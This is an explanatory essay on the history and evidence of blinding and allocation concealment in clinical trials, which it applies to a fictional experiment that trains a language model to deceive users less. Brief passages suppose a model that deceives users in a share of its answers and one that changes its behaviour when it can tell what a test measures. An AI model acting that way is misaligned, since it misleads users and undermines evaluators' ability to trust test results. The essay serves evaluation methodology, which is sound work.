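# Blinding and Allocation Concealment in Clinical Trials as a Precedent for AI Alignment Research

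## How medicine came to hide treatments from patients and assessors, 1784 to 1948

In a clinical trial, researchers give one group of people a treatment, give another group something else or nothing, and compare the results. Two of the standard safeguards withhold information about who gets which treatment. Blinding, also called masking, keeps a specified group from knowing, after assignment, which treatment each patient received. That group may be the patients, their clinicians, the outcome assessors who judge each patient's result, or the analysts who calculate the totals. Allocation concealment applies before assignment and prevents the people who enrol patients from foreseeing which treatment the next one will get.

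AI alignment researchers have a comparable problem. An alignment method is a technique, such as a form of training, meant to make an AI system behave as its developers or users intend. Testing one usually means having someone read a model's answers and judge which are honest or harmful. A reader who knows which model had the training, and hopes that it worked, may well see an improvement that is not there. Doctors call this observer bias, a systematic error in judging outcomes that comes from knowing or guessing the treatment. Medicine took more than 160 years to develop its defences, and the early tests differ mainly in what the organisers hid and from whom.

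### The commission on animal magnetism

Masked assessment and dummy controls both seem to have started in exorcism rites of the late sixteenth century (Kaptchuk, 2011, *A brief history of the evolution of methods to control observer biases*). Their first known use on a medical treatment was in Paris in 1784. Franz Anton Mesmer, a German physician who had arrived there six years before, taught that an invisible magnetic fluid runs through all bodies and that he could direct it to cure disease. His patients sat around a tub with iron rods sticking out of it while he or a pupil pointed a finger at them or pressed on the abdomen. Many fell into convulsions, which his followers called crises. Louis XVI appointed a commission to investigate, led by Benjamin Franklin and including the chemist Antoine Lavoisier. Mesmer would not deal with the commission, but his leading pupil, Charles Deslon, did.

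Deslon wanted the commissioners to judge the treatment by its cures. The Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism's *Report of Dr. Benjamin Franklin, and other commissioners*, published in English in 1785, explains that they refused because sick people often recover unaided, so a worthless treatment would be credited with natural recoveries. They looked instead for immediate effects on the body. They first tried the treatment on themselves, for two and a half hours at a time, and felt nothing they could attribute to the fluid. Of fourteen sick people, five seemed to feel something. The commissioners could not readily explain the reactions of three of them, but these were poor patients who were paid to take part and may have thought that a sensation would please those present.

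The commissioners began to manipulate what their subjects knew. A doctor named Jumelin, who had his own version of the method, magnetised a woman who reported heat wherever his hand pointed. When she was blindfolded, she felt heat in her head and pain in her eyes and left ear while he worked on her stomach and back. Jumelin then moved away, but the commissioners let her believe he was still magnetising her, and she felt the same sensations. The sensations faded when he silently started again fifteen minutes later. In later sessions the commissioners blocked all light with a bandage of rubber cups stuffed with down. One blindfolded man with medical knowledge wrongly believed that somebody had been magnetising him for ten minutes, and felt a heat in his loins that he compared to a stove.

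Laukaityte (2018), in *Mesmerising Science*, sorts the commission's experiments into two kinds, imagination without magnetism and magnetism without imagination. Most tested imagination without magnetism. In Franklin's orchard at Passy, Deslon magnetised one apricot tree while a twelve-year-old boy, whom he had picked for his sensitivity, waited indoors. The commissioners then led the boy, blindfolded, to four other trees. He sweated and coughed at the first, his headache grew worse at the next two, and at the fourth, about 24 feet from the magnetised tree, he fainted and his limbs went rigid. Deslon had insisted on staying in the orchard to point his cane at the magnetised tree, so some of the commissioners stood between him and the boy to block any signal. Deslon explained the result by saying that all trees hold some magnetism and that his presence had strengthened it. The commissioners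 replied that, if so, sensitive people could not walk in a garden without risk.

On another day, two of Deslon's patients sat in separate rooms, each believing that he was magnetising her. A commissioner pretended to be Deslon for one woman, whose eyes were covered, while the other woman faced a closed door. Nobody touched either of them, and both had full crises. The first woman later had another crisis at the fourth of a series of unmagnetised china basins, then drank calmly from the one that Deslon had magnetised.

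Testing magnetism without imagination took more preparation. The commissioners replaced the door between two rooms with paper stretched across the frame, and sent for the second woman, a seamstress, on the pretext of ordering linen. One of them magnetised her through the paper for thirty minutes, from a foot and a half away, while she chatted cheerfully. He then walked round and did the same where she could see him. Within three minutes she felt she was suffocating, and then she had convulsions.

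These tests were small and repeatedly used the same few people, mostly because they were known to react strongly. That hardly matters for the commission's question, because each subject served as her own comparison, and her reactions followed what she believed, regardless of what anyone did to her. But the commissioners blinded only the subjects. They knew the truth themselves while they asked the questions and recorded the answers, even though, as the Royal Commission on Animal Magnetism observed, a question that hinted at a place on the body could be enough to produce a sensation there.

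### Wooden rods, salt water and horse serum

In 1800, the physician John Haygarth applied the French idea to the Perkins tractor, a small metal rod that its inventor sold as an electrical cure for many complaints. According to the James Lind Library, an online archive on the history of treatment tests, Haygarth treated a series of patients with both the metal rods and identical-looking wooden ones, without telling them what he was testing. The wooden rods relieved rheumatism about as well as the metal ones. Treatment with the wooden rods was a sham, a procedure that imitates the real treatment in every respect except the part believed to work. Surgeons now use mock operations for the same purpose. As in Paris, the person running the test knew which treatment was real.

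A public experiment in Nuremberg closed that gap in 1835. *Inventing the randomized double-blind trial* (Stolberg, 2006) reconstructs the quarrel over homeopathy that led to it. Friedrich Wilhelm von Hoven, the city's senior health official, had written that homeopathic drugs were not medicine. Johann Jacob Reuter, the only homeopathic physician left in the city, challenged him to swallow salt in a standard homeopathic dilution, one part in a hundred, thirty times over. Reuter put the odds at ten to one that von Hoven would feel something extraordinary. Reuter's opponents responded by holding the experiment in a tavern, and more than 120 citizens came. Under the protocol set out in Löhner's *Die Homoöopathischen Kochsalzversuche zu Nürnberg*, everyone who entered signed a register and chose either to watch or to take part.

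The organisers numbered 100 vials, shuffled them in front of the crowd and split them into two lots of 50. Two pharmacists filled one lot with the salt dilution and the other with distilled snow water, and the list of which numbers held which liquid was sealed. A separate committee handed out the vials and recorded who got which number. Three weeks later, 50 of the 54 participants reported back, and eight of them had noticed something unusual. The organisers then opened the sealed list, which showed that five of the eight had taken the dilution and three had taken water. Neither the participants nor the people who distributed the vials and recorded the symptoms had known what was in them, an arrangement later writers call double-blind. Because nobody could choose who got the dilution, the test also had allocation concealment, a term that trial methodologists coined only in 1994.

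Yet Stolberg points to a bias that this secrecy did not remove. Most of the participants seem to have been against homeopathy, and they could discredit it by reporting that they had felt nothing, whatever was in the vial. Blinding keeps people from adjusting their reports to what they know they received. It doesn't help when people want to report the same thing regardless, and if enough of them do, a working medicine and plain water will look alike. A committee of the Milwaukee Academy of Medicine used the double-blind arrangement again in 1879–80 to compare a homeopathic remedy with sugar pills.

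Orthodox doctors already considered nearly every treatment in this list bogus, and Kaptchuk thinks this is why they tested them blind. The healers' claims clashed with accepted science, so when their patients improved, orthodox doctors assumed the improvement was an illusion and wanted a way to expose it. The healers quickly adopted blind tests too, hoping to show that their results did not depend on belief. Orthodox drugs had a scientific rationale, so they seemed reasonable enough to need no such test. But Austin Flint, an American physician, gave thirteen rheumatism patients only a placebo, an inert dummy treatment, and concluded in 1863 that the usual drugs were getting credit for natural recovery. William Gull in London came to much the same view after treating 21 rheumatic fever patients mostly with mint water. Even so, the profession took decades to start testing its own treatments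 blind.

Orthodox medicine began testing treatments blind around the end of the nineteenth century. It started with hypnotism and an extract of animal testicles, which had orthodox sponsors but were hard to believe in. The eminent physiologist Charles-Édouard Brown-Séquard claimed dramatic powers for the extract. German researchers then extended the practice to ordinary medicine. Between 1911 and 1914, Adolf Bingel gave 937 diphtheria patients, in alternation, either antitoxin serum or plain horse serum. Neither the patients nor the other doctors on the ward knew who received which. Bingel did know, so he didn't trust his own observations and relied on his assistants, whose judgement he described as "completely without prejudice". They detected no difference between the serums.

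The pharmacologist Paul Martini published a textbook on such methods in 1932, shortly before the Nazi period wrecked German academic medicine. Pharmacologists in the United States learned from the Germans and from American "quackbusters", who had continued to use blind tests to challenge dubious cures. Harry Gold of Cornell University became the most insistent American advocate of blinding for medicine in general, and Kaptchuk gives him much of the credit for its spread there. Even so, blind assessment remained marginal in medical research until doctors had accepted a separate reform in how they assigned patients to groups.

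### The streptomycin trial

Bingel used alternation, the usual way to get two comparable groups, in which the first patient gets the treatment, the second does not, and so on. In 1854 the army doctor and statistician Thomas Graham Balfour had divided 151 boys this way to see whether belladonna prevents scarlet fever. He wrote that he did it "to avoid the imputation of selection". His worry is now called selection bias, a systematic difference between the groups before treatment starts. But alternation lets the doctor see whose turn comes next. The doctor can make a patient who looks too ill to benefit wait a day, until the next place is in the control group. *Mechanisms and direction of allocation bias in randomised clinical trials* mentions that a doctor who can predict the group may also describe the trial differently to the patient.

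Austin Bradford Hill, Britain's leading medical statistician, encountered this problem in 1933. In a pneumonia trial under the Medical Research Council, the country's public funder of medical research, the two groups were so unequal in size that the doctors could not have been alternating strictly. Chalmers (2010) argues in *Why the 1948 MRC trial of streptomycin used treatment allocation based on random numbers* that Hill understood from this that doctors must not see the schedule. The Council's next attempt was a trial of the mould extract patulin against the common cold in 1943–44. A nurse in a separate room used an elaborate rotation to assign more than a thousand workers with colds to four coded bottles, and neither doctor nor patient knew what a bottle held. Patulin had no effect. D'Arcy Hart, who was secretary to that trial and to the streptomycin trial after it, thought it perhaps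 the last rigorous trial of its type (*A change in scientific approach*, 1999).

Streptomycin, an antibiotic isolated in New Jersey in 1943, was the first drug that looked likely to work against tuberculosis, which was killing some 25,000 people a year in Britain. The British government could afford only a little. *Use of randomisation in the Medical Research Council's clinical trial of streptomycin* (Yoshioka, 1998) describes radio appeals for the drug and a black market in it. Researchers could not test the drug just by treating people and counting the survivors, because tuberculosis of the lungs sometimes clears up by itself. Sanocrysin, a gold compound that was popular for about a decade from 1925, had already misled them. In Detroit in 1931, a team flipped a coin to decide which of two matched groups would get sanocrysin and gave the other group distilled water, and the water group did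 better.

Under Hill's scheme, a panel first decided whether a patient qualified, which meant being between 15 and 30 with severe, recent disease in both lungs. Someone at the central office opened the next numbered envelope for that hospital and sex only after the panel had accepted the patient. The card inside was marked S for streptomycin or C for control. Hill had set the order of the cards with random sampling numbers, and neither the investigators nor the trial's coordinator knew it. The Medical Research Council's *Streptomycin treatment of pulmonary tuberculosis* (1948) described these precautions, and historians regard the trial as a landmark largely because of them.

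Historians disagree about why the streptomycin trial used random numbers when alternation had seemed good enough. Several see the influence of R. A. Fisher, who had worked out the statistical theory of randomised experiments. Chalmers disputes this. He argues that the purpose was to make the next assignment unpredictable, and that producing a fair sequence is easy compared with getting busy doctors to follow it. *J Guy Scadding and the move from alternation to randomization* includes a letter from Scadding, a committee member, that supports Chalmers. Scadding recalled that the committee knew blinding would be impossible, worried about bias in allocation for that reason, and so readily accepted Hill's numbers. Yoshioka adds a political motive. With so many people begging for the drug, a scheme in which no doctor chose who got it protected the doctors. When a senior physician caught tuberculosis,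 the Council found him streptomycin outside the trial so as to leave the system intact. These explanations are reasonably compatible, since favouritism by doctors would also have biased the selection of patients for treatment.

All 107 patients in the MRC streptomycin trial had bed rest, the standard treatment of the time, and 55 also had streptomycin. The 52 controls had no dummy injections, because the researchers thought it wrong to inject sick people with something inert just to hide who was getting the drug. The doctors therefore knew which patients were on streptomycin. Control patients never learned during their stay that they were controls. Crofton (2004), who coordinated the trial at one of the hospitals, recalls in *The MRC randomized trial of streptomycin and its legacy* that neither group knew there was a trial at all. No ethics committee would now allow that. The researchers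 could still blind the outcome assessors, so three specialists graded the monthly chest X-rays, and bacteriologists examined the sputum, without knowing which patients had received the drug.

After six months, 4 of the 55 streptomycin patients had died (7%), against 14 of the 52 on bed rest alone (27%). Crofton gives 15 deaths among the controls, but Armitage (2009), in *A statistical note on the analysis of the 1948 MRC streptomycin trial*, puts the ratio of the two death rates at 3.70, which fits 14. The X-rays also showed an advantage for streptomycin. The advantage did not last, as the bacteria became resistant to the drug. By Crofton's count, another 8 streptomycin patients and 9 controls died over the following six months.

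Observer bias cannot explain the gap in mortality, because recording a death requires no interpretation. Performance bias, a systematic difference in care or behaviour between the groups other than the treatment under test, is harder to rule out. D'Arcy Hart conceded that the trial was not double-blind, had no placebo and kept the two groups in different hospital surroundings, and he rated it below the patulin trial on all these counts. If nurses on the streptomycin wards had felt more hopeful and watched their patients more closely, some patients would have survived because of the nursing, and blind reading of X-rays would not have revealed it. However, the hospitals did keep to the same regimen for both groups, and attentive nursing seems unlikely to have reduced mortality from 27% to 7% when the best available care for the disease was rest.

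Random assignment with allocation concealment guards against selection bias. Blinding patients and clinicians guards against performance bias, and blinding outcome assessors guards against observer bias. When patients report their own symptoms, as in Passy and Nuremberg, they are the assessors, so blinding them guards against both performance and observer bias. None of these safeguards can replace another. Hill's team concealed the allocation and blinded the assessors, but the clinicians knew which treatment each patient received. Bingel had blinded his clinicians and patients, but anyone who knew which serum the last patient got could have predicted the next assignment.

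### A fictional example: training a model to deceive less

In a fictional experiment, a team trains a language model to deceive its users less. The team keeps an untreated copy of the model, gives both copies the same 500 prompts, and asks graders to mark each answer as deceptive or not. The graders mark 150 of the untreated copy's answers as deceptive (30%) and 90 of the treated copy's (18%). The odds of a deceptive answer fall from 150:350 to 90:410, an odds ratio of about 0.51, where 1 would mean no effect.

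| Role | In the streptomycin trial | In the fictional experiment | What someone in this role can distort by knowing the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient | A person with tuberculosis | The model, as an untreated and a treated copy | Its own behaviour, if it can tell what the test is about |
| Clinician | Ward doctors and nurses | The engineers who train the copies and run the prompts | Handling, such as rerunning a bad answer from the treated copy only |
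| Outcome assessor | X-ray readers and bacteriologists | The graders: people, or an LLM judge (a language model that grades another model's outputs) | The verdict on borderline answers |
| Analyst | Hill and his two colleagues | Whoever counts the verdicts | Which answers to exclude and which comparison to report |

The parallel is inexact in one respect, because a trial has many patients who differ before treatment, while here there are two copies of one model. Using identical copies and identical prompts removes the most obvious source of selection bias. That bias would return if the team gave each copy different prompts and let someone who knew which copy was which assign them.

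The graders are the more pressing worry. They work for the team that designed the training, and everyone there has reasons to expect it to succeed, roughly as nineteenth-century doctors did with their own drugs. Chance would hardly ever produce a gap of 60 answers between two equally deceptive copies, but slightly biased grading might. If the graders know which copy wrote each answer, they might shade 40 of their 1,000 verdicts, excusing 20 borderline answers from the treated copy and marking as deceptive 20 from the untreated copy that they would otherwise have passed. Blind graders would then have counted 130 deceptive answers from the untreated copy and 110 from the treated one. That is a difference of four percentage points rather than the twelve the team reported, and it is small enough to be due to chance.

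## How far unblinded assessors inflate a treatment's effect

The 40 shaded verdicts in that example are made up. To measure the bias in real studies, researchers collect trials in which two sets of assessors judged the same outcome in the same patients, and only one set knew which treatment each patient had received.

The usual example is a Canadian multiple sclerosis trial. It compared the drug cyclophosphamide and plasma exchange, which replaces the liquid part of the blood, with a placebo that included sham plasma exchange. Each patient saw one blinded and one unblinded neurologist. *The impact of blinding on the results* (Noseworthy, Ebers and colleagues, 1994) reported that the blinded neurologists found neither treatment better than the placebo, while the unblinded neurologists found a significant benefit from plasma exchange. But *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary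 outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) points out that this benefit appeared at only some time points and for only one of the two treatments, so the case may not be typical.

Many researchers have compared trials that blinded their assessors with trials that did not, but these comparisons can be confounded. Teams that blind their assessors may also run larger trials and conceal the allocation better, and either could account for a difference in results. When a blinded and an unblinded assessor both judge each patient, the patients, treatment and nursing are the same for both. If the unblinded assessor still sees a bigger benefit, the most likely reason is that they know which treatment each patient received.

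### The ratio of odds ratios

An odds ratio, like the 0.51 in the fictional experiment, divides the treated group's odds of a bad outcome by the control group's, so a value below 1 favours the treatment. A trial with two sets of assessors has two odds ratios, and the ratio of odds ratios (ROR) compares them:

ROR = odds ratio from unblinded assessors ÷ odds ratio from blinded assessors

That 0.51 came from the unblinded graders. The blind graders counted 110 deceptive answers out of 500 from the treated copy and 130 out of 500 from the untreated one, so their odds ratio is (110/390) ÷ (130/370), or 0.80. The ROR is 0.51 ÷ 0.80, or 0.64. An ROR below 1 means the treatment looks more effective in the unblinded result than in the blind one.

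Researchers usually describe an ROR of 0.64 as a 36% exaggeration, meaning that the unblinded odds ratio is 36% lower than the blinded one. This figure is easy to mistake for the error in the gain itself, which can be much larger. In this example, the bias tripled the gain, from 20 answers to 60.

### Hróbjartsson's reviews, 2012 to 2014

The made-up graders happen to match the average that Hróbjartsson and colleagues found in 2012 for binary outcomes, which have only two possible values, such as healed or not healed. The reviewers identified 25 suitable trials, but only six had published usable results from both blinded and unblinded assessors. They obtained data for 21 trials with 4,391 patients by writing to the investigators and searching US Food and Drug Administration files. Most of the trials tested surgery or another procedure, and the assessors judged things such as wounds, fractures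 and chest pain. The reviewers who rated each trial's weaknesses were also blinded, working from copies that left out the comparison between blinded and unblinded results.

Unblinded assessors gave the more favourable result in 15 of the 21 trials. The average ROR was 0.64, with a 95% confidence interval (roughly, the range of averages compatible with the data) of 0.43 to 0.96.

The blinded and unblinded assessors often used different procedures, so blinding may not explain all of the difference between their results. In one trial of a wound dressing, a nurse who knew the treatment inspected each wound in person, while nine blinded nurses looked at photographs. People judging from photographs probably make more random errors, which make the two treatment groups look more alike. The blinded nurses would then find a smaller effect even if the unblinded nurse was unbiased. In the five trials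 where both sets of assessors used the same procedure, the ROR was 0.72, close to the overall figure, but the interval of 0.27 to 1.92 is too wide to show whether the difference in procedures matters.

In 2013, Hróbjartsson's group reviewed trials whose outcomes were scores on a scale. To compare results across different scales, the reviewers divided the difference between treated and control patients by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary from patient to patient. They pooled 16 trials with 2,854 patients. Blinded assessors found an average effect of −0.34, where a negative number favours the treatment. Unblinded assessors added another −0.23 (−0.40 to −0.06). Dividing 0.23 by 0.34 gives an exaggeration of 68%, with an interval from 14% to 230%. The percentage also depends on how well the treatment works. A bias of −0.23 would add 29% to a large effect of −0.8 but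 more than double a small effect of −0.2.

*Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (2014) covered outcomes that measure the time until an event, such as a disease getting worse. The usual statistic for these is the hazard ratio, which compares how fast the event occurs in the two groups. In seven trials comparing a new treatment with a standard control, the ratio of unblinded to blinded hazard ratios was 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93), again in the new treatment's favour.

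In four other trials, unblinded assessors favoured the control, with a ratio of 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82). All four compared a new oral form of a drug with the intravenous form, the control, in cytomegalovirus retinitis, a viral infection of the eye. Presumably the assessors trusted the intravenous form more. Pooling all eleven trials gives 0.88, which describes neither set because the two opposite biases partly cancel out.

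### The current estimate

Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues (2025) updated this work in *Empirical evidence of observer bias in randomized clinical trials* (*Journal of Clinical Epidemiology*). They combined trials from the earlier reviews with trials found in a new search up to 2024, covering both binary outcomes and scales. This gave them 66 trials with 9,451 patients across 18 specialties. They pooled 43 of the trials and found an ROR of 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92). Adding imputed results for the other 23 made little difference. This average indicates somewhat less bias than the one from 2012 and is based on about twice as many trials.

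The bias was larger in trials of non-drug treatments, with an ROR of 0.62 (0.46 to 0.84), and in industry-funded trials, with an ROR of 0.57 (0.37 to 0.88). The funding result should worry alignment researchers, because the company that develops a training method often also pays for its test. The 2012 review found a similar difference, with RORs of 0.51 for industry-funded trials and 0.88 for the rest. It only weakly confirms the result, because Salazar's team reused the earlier trials and all these intervals are wide.

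There is little evidence that a company could prevent biased grading by hiring graders who have no stake in the result but know which copy is which. Salazar's team scored how involved each unblinded assessor was in the trial, as a rough guide to how much that person wanted the treatment to succeed. The team also scored how subjective each outcome was. Neither score had a detectable relation to the bias. With 43 trials, the team could easily have missed a real relation, but a company that wants unbiased grading has better reason to rely on blinding than on its graders' independence.

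### Applying the average to the fictional experiment

Suppose the fictional team's graders were unblinded and exactly as biased as Salazar's average, an ROR of 0.71. The ROR is the unblinded odds ratio divided by the blinded one, so dividing the team's odds ratio of 0.51 by 0.71 gives a blinded odds ratio of 0.72.

If the untreated copy's count stays at 150, its odds of a deceptive answer are 150/350, or 0.43. The treated copy's odds are then 0.72 × 0.43, or 0.31. That is a proportion of 0.31/1.31, just under 24%, or about 118 of the 500 answers, where the team reported 90. The gain shrinks from 60 answers to about 32, so a bias that researchers would describe as 29% produced nearly half of the apparent improvement.

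The medical figure is only an illustration here, because people who grade a model's answers may be more or less biased than doctors who inspect wounds. Even within medicine, Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise against using their average to correct a trial's result, because nobody can safely predict the size or direction of the bias in a particular trial.

The illustration does show how few verdicts have to change. Going from 90 to 118 takes 28 verdicts out of 1,000, or just under 3%. The proportion is similarly small in real trials. In the 2012 review, reclassifying a median of 3% of the patients was enough to remove the difference between the blinded and unblinded results. In the Canadian trial, reclassifying two patients out of 140 was enough.

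High agreement between graders is therefore weak evidence that bias is small. The fictional graders could agree with blind colleagues on 97% of the answers and still double the measured gain. Blinded and unblinded assessors in the 2012 review agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and most of their disagreements must have cancelled out, since so few changes were needed to remove the bias. Regrading a small sample blind does not help much either. In a random tenth of its 1,000 answers, the team could expect to catch about three of the 28 shaded verdicts, and would struggle to tell them from ordinary disagreement. Hróbjartsson and colleagues advise trials against such partial checks for this reason. Where grading takes little time or money, the team can have every answer graded blind.

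### What the average hides

Individual RORs in the 2012 review ranged from 0.02 to 14.4. Much of that spread is due to chance, because some of the trials were tiny. But *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (2016), which gathered the three Hróbjartsson reviews, found moderate inconsistency within them and estimated that 24% to 46% of the variation was not due to chance. The confidence interval of 0.55 to 0.92 around Salazar's estimate is only for the average ROR, so a single trial can easily fall outside it.

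The bias varies partly because assessors want different results. The reviews probably mix trials whose assessors were neutral with trials whose assessors hoped for an effect, and in the second kind the bias must be well above the average. Assessors can also favour the control. Those in the retinitis trials seem to have preferred the older form of the drug, and Hróbjartsson's group suggests that a conscientious assessor may overcompensate for an expected bias. A grader who is sceptical of a new alignment method, or anxious not to seem loyal to the company, could similarly underrate the method.

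The bias is almost absent in cancer trials. *Detection bias in open-label trials of anticancer drugs* (Funada, Luo and colleagues, 2023) analysed 114 reports of trials in which the hospital doctors knew the treatment and central reviewers judged the same tumours separately. The doctors' results favoured the treatment only slightly more than the reviewers' did on the time until the cancer grew or the patient died (ratio of hazard ratios 0.95, 0.91 to 0.98). On average, the two did not differ on whether the tumour shrank enough to count as a response (ratio of odds ratios 1.00, 0.91 to 1.09). *Survival Assessment by Central Review vs. Local Investigator in Metastatic Melanoma* (2026) also found that the two kinds of assessor rarely led to different statistical conclusions.

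Doctors generally measure tumours on scans by published rules, so their hopes may affect the result less than when they judge a wound by general impression. But only 63% of the reports that Funada and colleagues analysed made clear that the central reviewers were blind. Many other trials had used both local and central assessors but published results from only one, and the missing comparisons may be those in which the two disagreed most.

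Other attempts at an overall figure also come out milder than Salazar's. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, combined three earlier sets of within-trial comparisons, 83 trials in all, and got an ROR of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92). They rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate. Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024) reviewed the research on trial design and still called the overestimate substantial for subjective outcomes. The estimates disagree about the size of the average bias, and for the fictional team the choice between them matters a good deal:

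| Assumed ROR | Source of the figure | Treated copy's deceptive answers under blind grading | Gain over the untreated copy's 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | Funada and colleagues, tumour response | 90 | 60 |
| 0.86 | Pitre and colleagues | 102 | 48 |
| 0.71 | Salazar and colleagues, all pooled trials | 118 | 32 |
| 0.62 | Salazar and colleagues, non-drug trials | 131 | 19 |
| 0.57 | Salazar and colleagues, industry-funded trials | 139 | 11 |

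In the last two rows, the remaining gain is small enough to be due to chance. The team could not tell from its unblinded verdicts which row described its situation.

The table also keeps the untreated copy at 150 deceptive answers, but blind grading would probably change that number too. The unblinded assessors in the 2012 review were lenient with both groups, unlike the graders in the original example, who were lenient with the treated copy and harsh with the untreated one. Compared with blinded assessors, they recorded 35% fewer treatment failures in the treated groups (421 against 649) and 18% fewer in the control groups (563 against 686). If the fictional graders had missed deceptive answers in the same proportions, blind grading would have found about 139 from the treated copy and 183 from the untreated one. The training would still look useful, but the treated copy would be deceiving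 users in 28% of its answers, not the 18% the team reported.

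## Which outcomes are open to this bias

Blinding takes time and money, so trial designers want to know when they can skip it. The common rule is that it matters for subjective outcomes, which depend on someone's judgement, and hardly at all for objective ones, such as death from any cause. Researchers who test psychological treatments seem to follow the first half of the rule. *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled trials of psychological interventions* covers 52 trials, and all 18 that relied on an assessor's rating reported that the assessors were blind. An alignment team following the whole rule would blind the people who grade honesty but skip blinding when a program does the grading.

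Trials with two sets of assessors cannot test this rule well, because a death does not need to be assessed twice. Researchers instead use meta-epidemiological studies, which measure how a design feature such as blinding relates to the results of many trials. They usually start from published meta-analyses, each of which pools trials on the same medical question. Within each meta-analysis they calculate an ROR, which compares different trials with different patients, and then they average the RORs.

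### Evidence for the rule

*Empirical evidence of bias in treatment effect estimates in controlled trials* (Wood, Egger and colleagues, 2008) combined three such studies, covering 146 meta-analyses and 1,346 trials. Lack of blinding was associated with an ROR of 0.75 (0.61 to 0.93) for subjective outcomes. For objective outcomes the ROR was 1.01 (0.92 to 1.10), so effect estimates were practically the same in blinded and unblinded trials.

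In the BRANDO project, Savović, Jones and colleagues enlarged the collection to 234 meta-analyses and 1,973 trials (*Influence of reported study design characteristics on intervention effect estimates*, 2012). Trials that were not clearly double-blind had an ROR of 0.78 (0.65 to 0.92) for subjective outcomes. The bias varied considerably between trials of the same treatment. If it follows a bell curve, the ROR of a single unblinded trial with a subjective outcome could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.6, based on the BRANDO figures.

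The 2016 review *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* covered 24 studies and also concluded that bias is greatest for subjective outcomes. This is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the review's figure for double blinding and subjective outcomes came from BRANDO alone, which includes all of Wood's data. Its figures for unblinded assessors of subjective outcomes came from Hróbjartsson's reviews, which had no objective outcomes for comparison. In the 2016 review, four studies of assessor blinding that mixed subjective and objective outcomes gave a pooled ROR of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13).

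"Double-blind" is also a vague label. It can cover patients, clinicians and assessors together, so the BRANDO result might be due to patients who felt better because they knew they had the new drug. An alignment team deciding whether to blind its graders needs an estimate of the effect of blinding assessors alone.

### Evidence against it

*Association Between Risk-of-Bias Assessments and Results of Randomized Trials in Cochrane Reviews* (Savović, Turner and colleagues, 2017), known as the ROBES study, tested the rule on a new collection of 2,443 trials. The trials came from reviews by Cochrane, which compiles evidence on medical treatments. Lack of blinding was associated with an ROR of 0.83 for both subjective outcomes and deaths.

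Observer bias cannot explain the figure for deaths. Either the unblinded trials treated their two groups differently, or they differed from the blinded trials in some other way. Some trials may also have been misclassified. ROBES used Cochrane reviewers' ratings of how risky each trial's blinding was, and Pitre and colleagues point out that such ratings may reflect what a reviewer thinks blinding does. A reviewer who believes the common rule may rate an unblinded trial as low risk because its outcome is death, and the trial is then counted as blinded. ROBES did reproduce one part of the BRANDO result, that the bias was least predictable for subjective outcomes.

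Moustgaard, Clayton, Hróbjartsson and colleagues (2020) examined the blinding of patients, clinicians and assessors separately in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*. Their study, MetaBLIND, covered 142 meta-analyses and 1,153 trials. They used each trial's publications to work out who was blind, and wrote to some of the investigators when this was unclear. For subjective outcomes judged by assessors, they compared 199 trials in which the assessors were blind with 198 in which they were not or their status was unclear. The ratio of odds ratios (ROR) was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18).

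The team also scored these outcomes from 1 to 3 by how much they depend on the observer's judgement. Heart rate scored 1, infection of a surgical wound 2 and a depression scale 3. The RORs for scores 1, 2 and 3 were 0.94, 1.05 and 1.10. They rose with subjectivity when, under the rule, they should have fallen, but the intervals are too wide for the order to mean much. Moustgaard and colleagues were surprised by their results and still recommend blinding wherever it is feasible.

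| Study | What counts as unblinded | ROR, objective outcomes | ROR, subjective outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wood and colleagues | No blinding | 1.01 | 0.75 |
| BRANDO | Not clearly double-blind | 0.92 (deaths), 0.93 (other) | 0.78 |
| ROBES | High or unclear risk of bias from lack of blinding | 0.83 (deaths), 0.94 (other) | 0.83 |
| MetaBLIND | Assessors not clearly blind | 0.94 | 1.01 |

Salazar's team also found no clear relation between bias and how subjective the outcome was in the trials it pooled (P = .53; the usual threshold is below .05), but 30 of the 43 trials had highly subjective outcomes, which left only 13 to compare them with.

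### Why the studies disagree

Confounding probably accounts for part of the disagreement. In MetaBLIND, the odds of adequate allocation concealment were three times as high in trials with blinded assessors. Confounding may also affect Wood's results, in which poor or unclear concealment was associated with an ROR of 0.69 for subjective outcomes and 0.91 for objective ones. Selection bias should distort death counts as well as symptom scores, so a plausible explanation for the difference is that the badly concealed trials had other faults too, including unblinded assessors.

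Confounding of that sort makes lack of blinding look worse than it is, so it cannot explain why MetaBLIND found no effect of blinding. But confounding can also make lack of blinding look less harmful than it is. Unblinded trials are often more pragmatic, in that they admit many kinds of patient and do little to make sure that patients take the drug. The drug then tends to do less good, which could hide an exaggeration by the assessors. Moustgaard and colleagues adjusted for concealment, missing data and trial size, one at a time, and the result hardly changed, but they had no measure of how pragmatic a trial was.

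Some trials are also mislabelled. In BRANDO, separate research teams that had classified the same trials agreed about blinding in 80% to 100% of cases, but the trial reports they read may have been wrong. If a report described a placebo-controlled drug trial as double-blind, MetaBLIND counted the assessors as blind unless the report stated otherwise. If the true ROR were Salazar's average of 0.71 and one trial in five were in the wrong group, the measured ROR would be about 0.81, hiding about a third of the exaggeration. MetaBLIND had planned to repeat its analysis with only the trials whose blinding status was certain, but there were too few.

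The RORs of 0.71 and 1.01 are also more compatible than they look, because Salazar's interval and MetaBLIND's overlap between 0.86 and 0.92. Pitre and colleagues pooled comparisons from 12 studies between trials with blinded assessors and trials with unblinded ones, and got 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96), close to their 0.86 from within-trial comparisons. They rated the between-trial figure less certain, mostly because of confounding and selective reporting. Restricting the between-trial analysis to subjective outcomes made little difference.

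Other reviews have mixed results. *Trial-level characteristics associate with treatment effect estimates*, a review of 80 meta-epidemiological studies, gives the rule some support. Trials without clear double blinding reported significantly larger effects in 5 of 15 analyses of binary outcomes, and in 4 of 5 when the outcomes were subjective. *Quantifying Bias in Randomized Controlled Trials in Child Health* found no notable difference for either subjective or objective outcomes.

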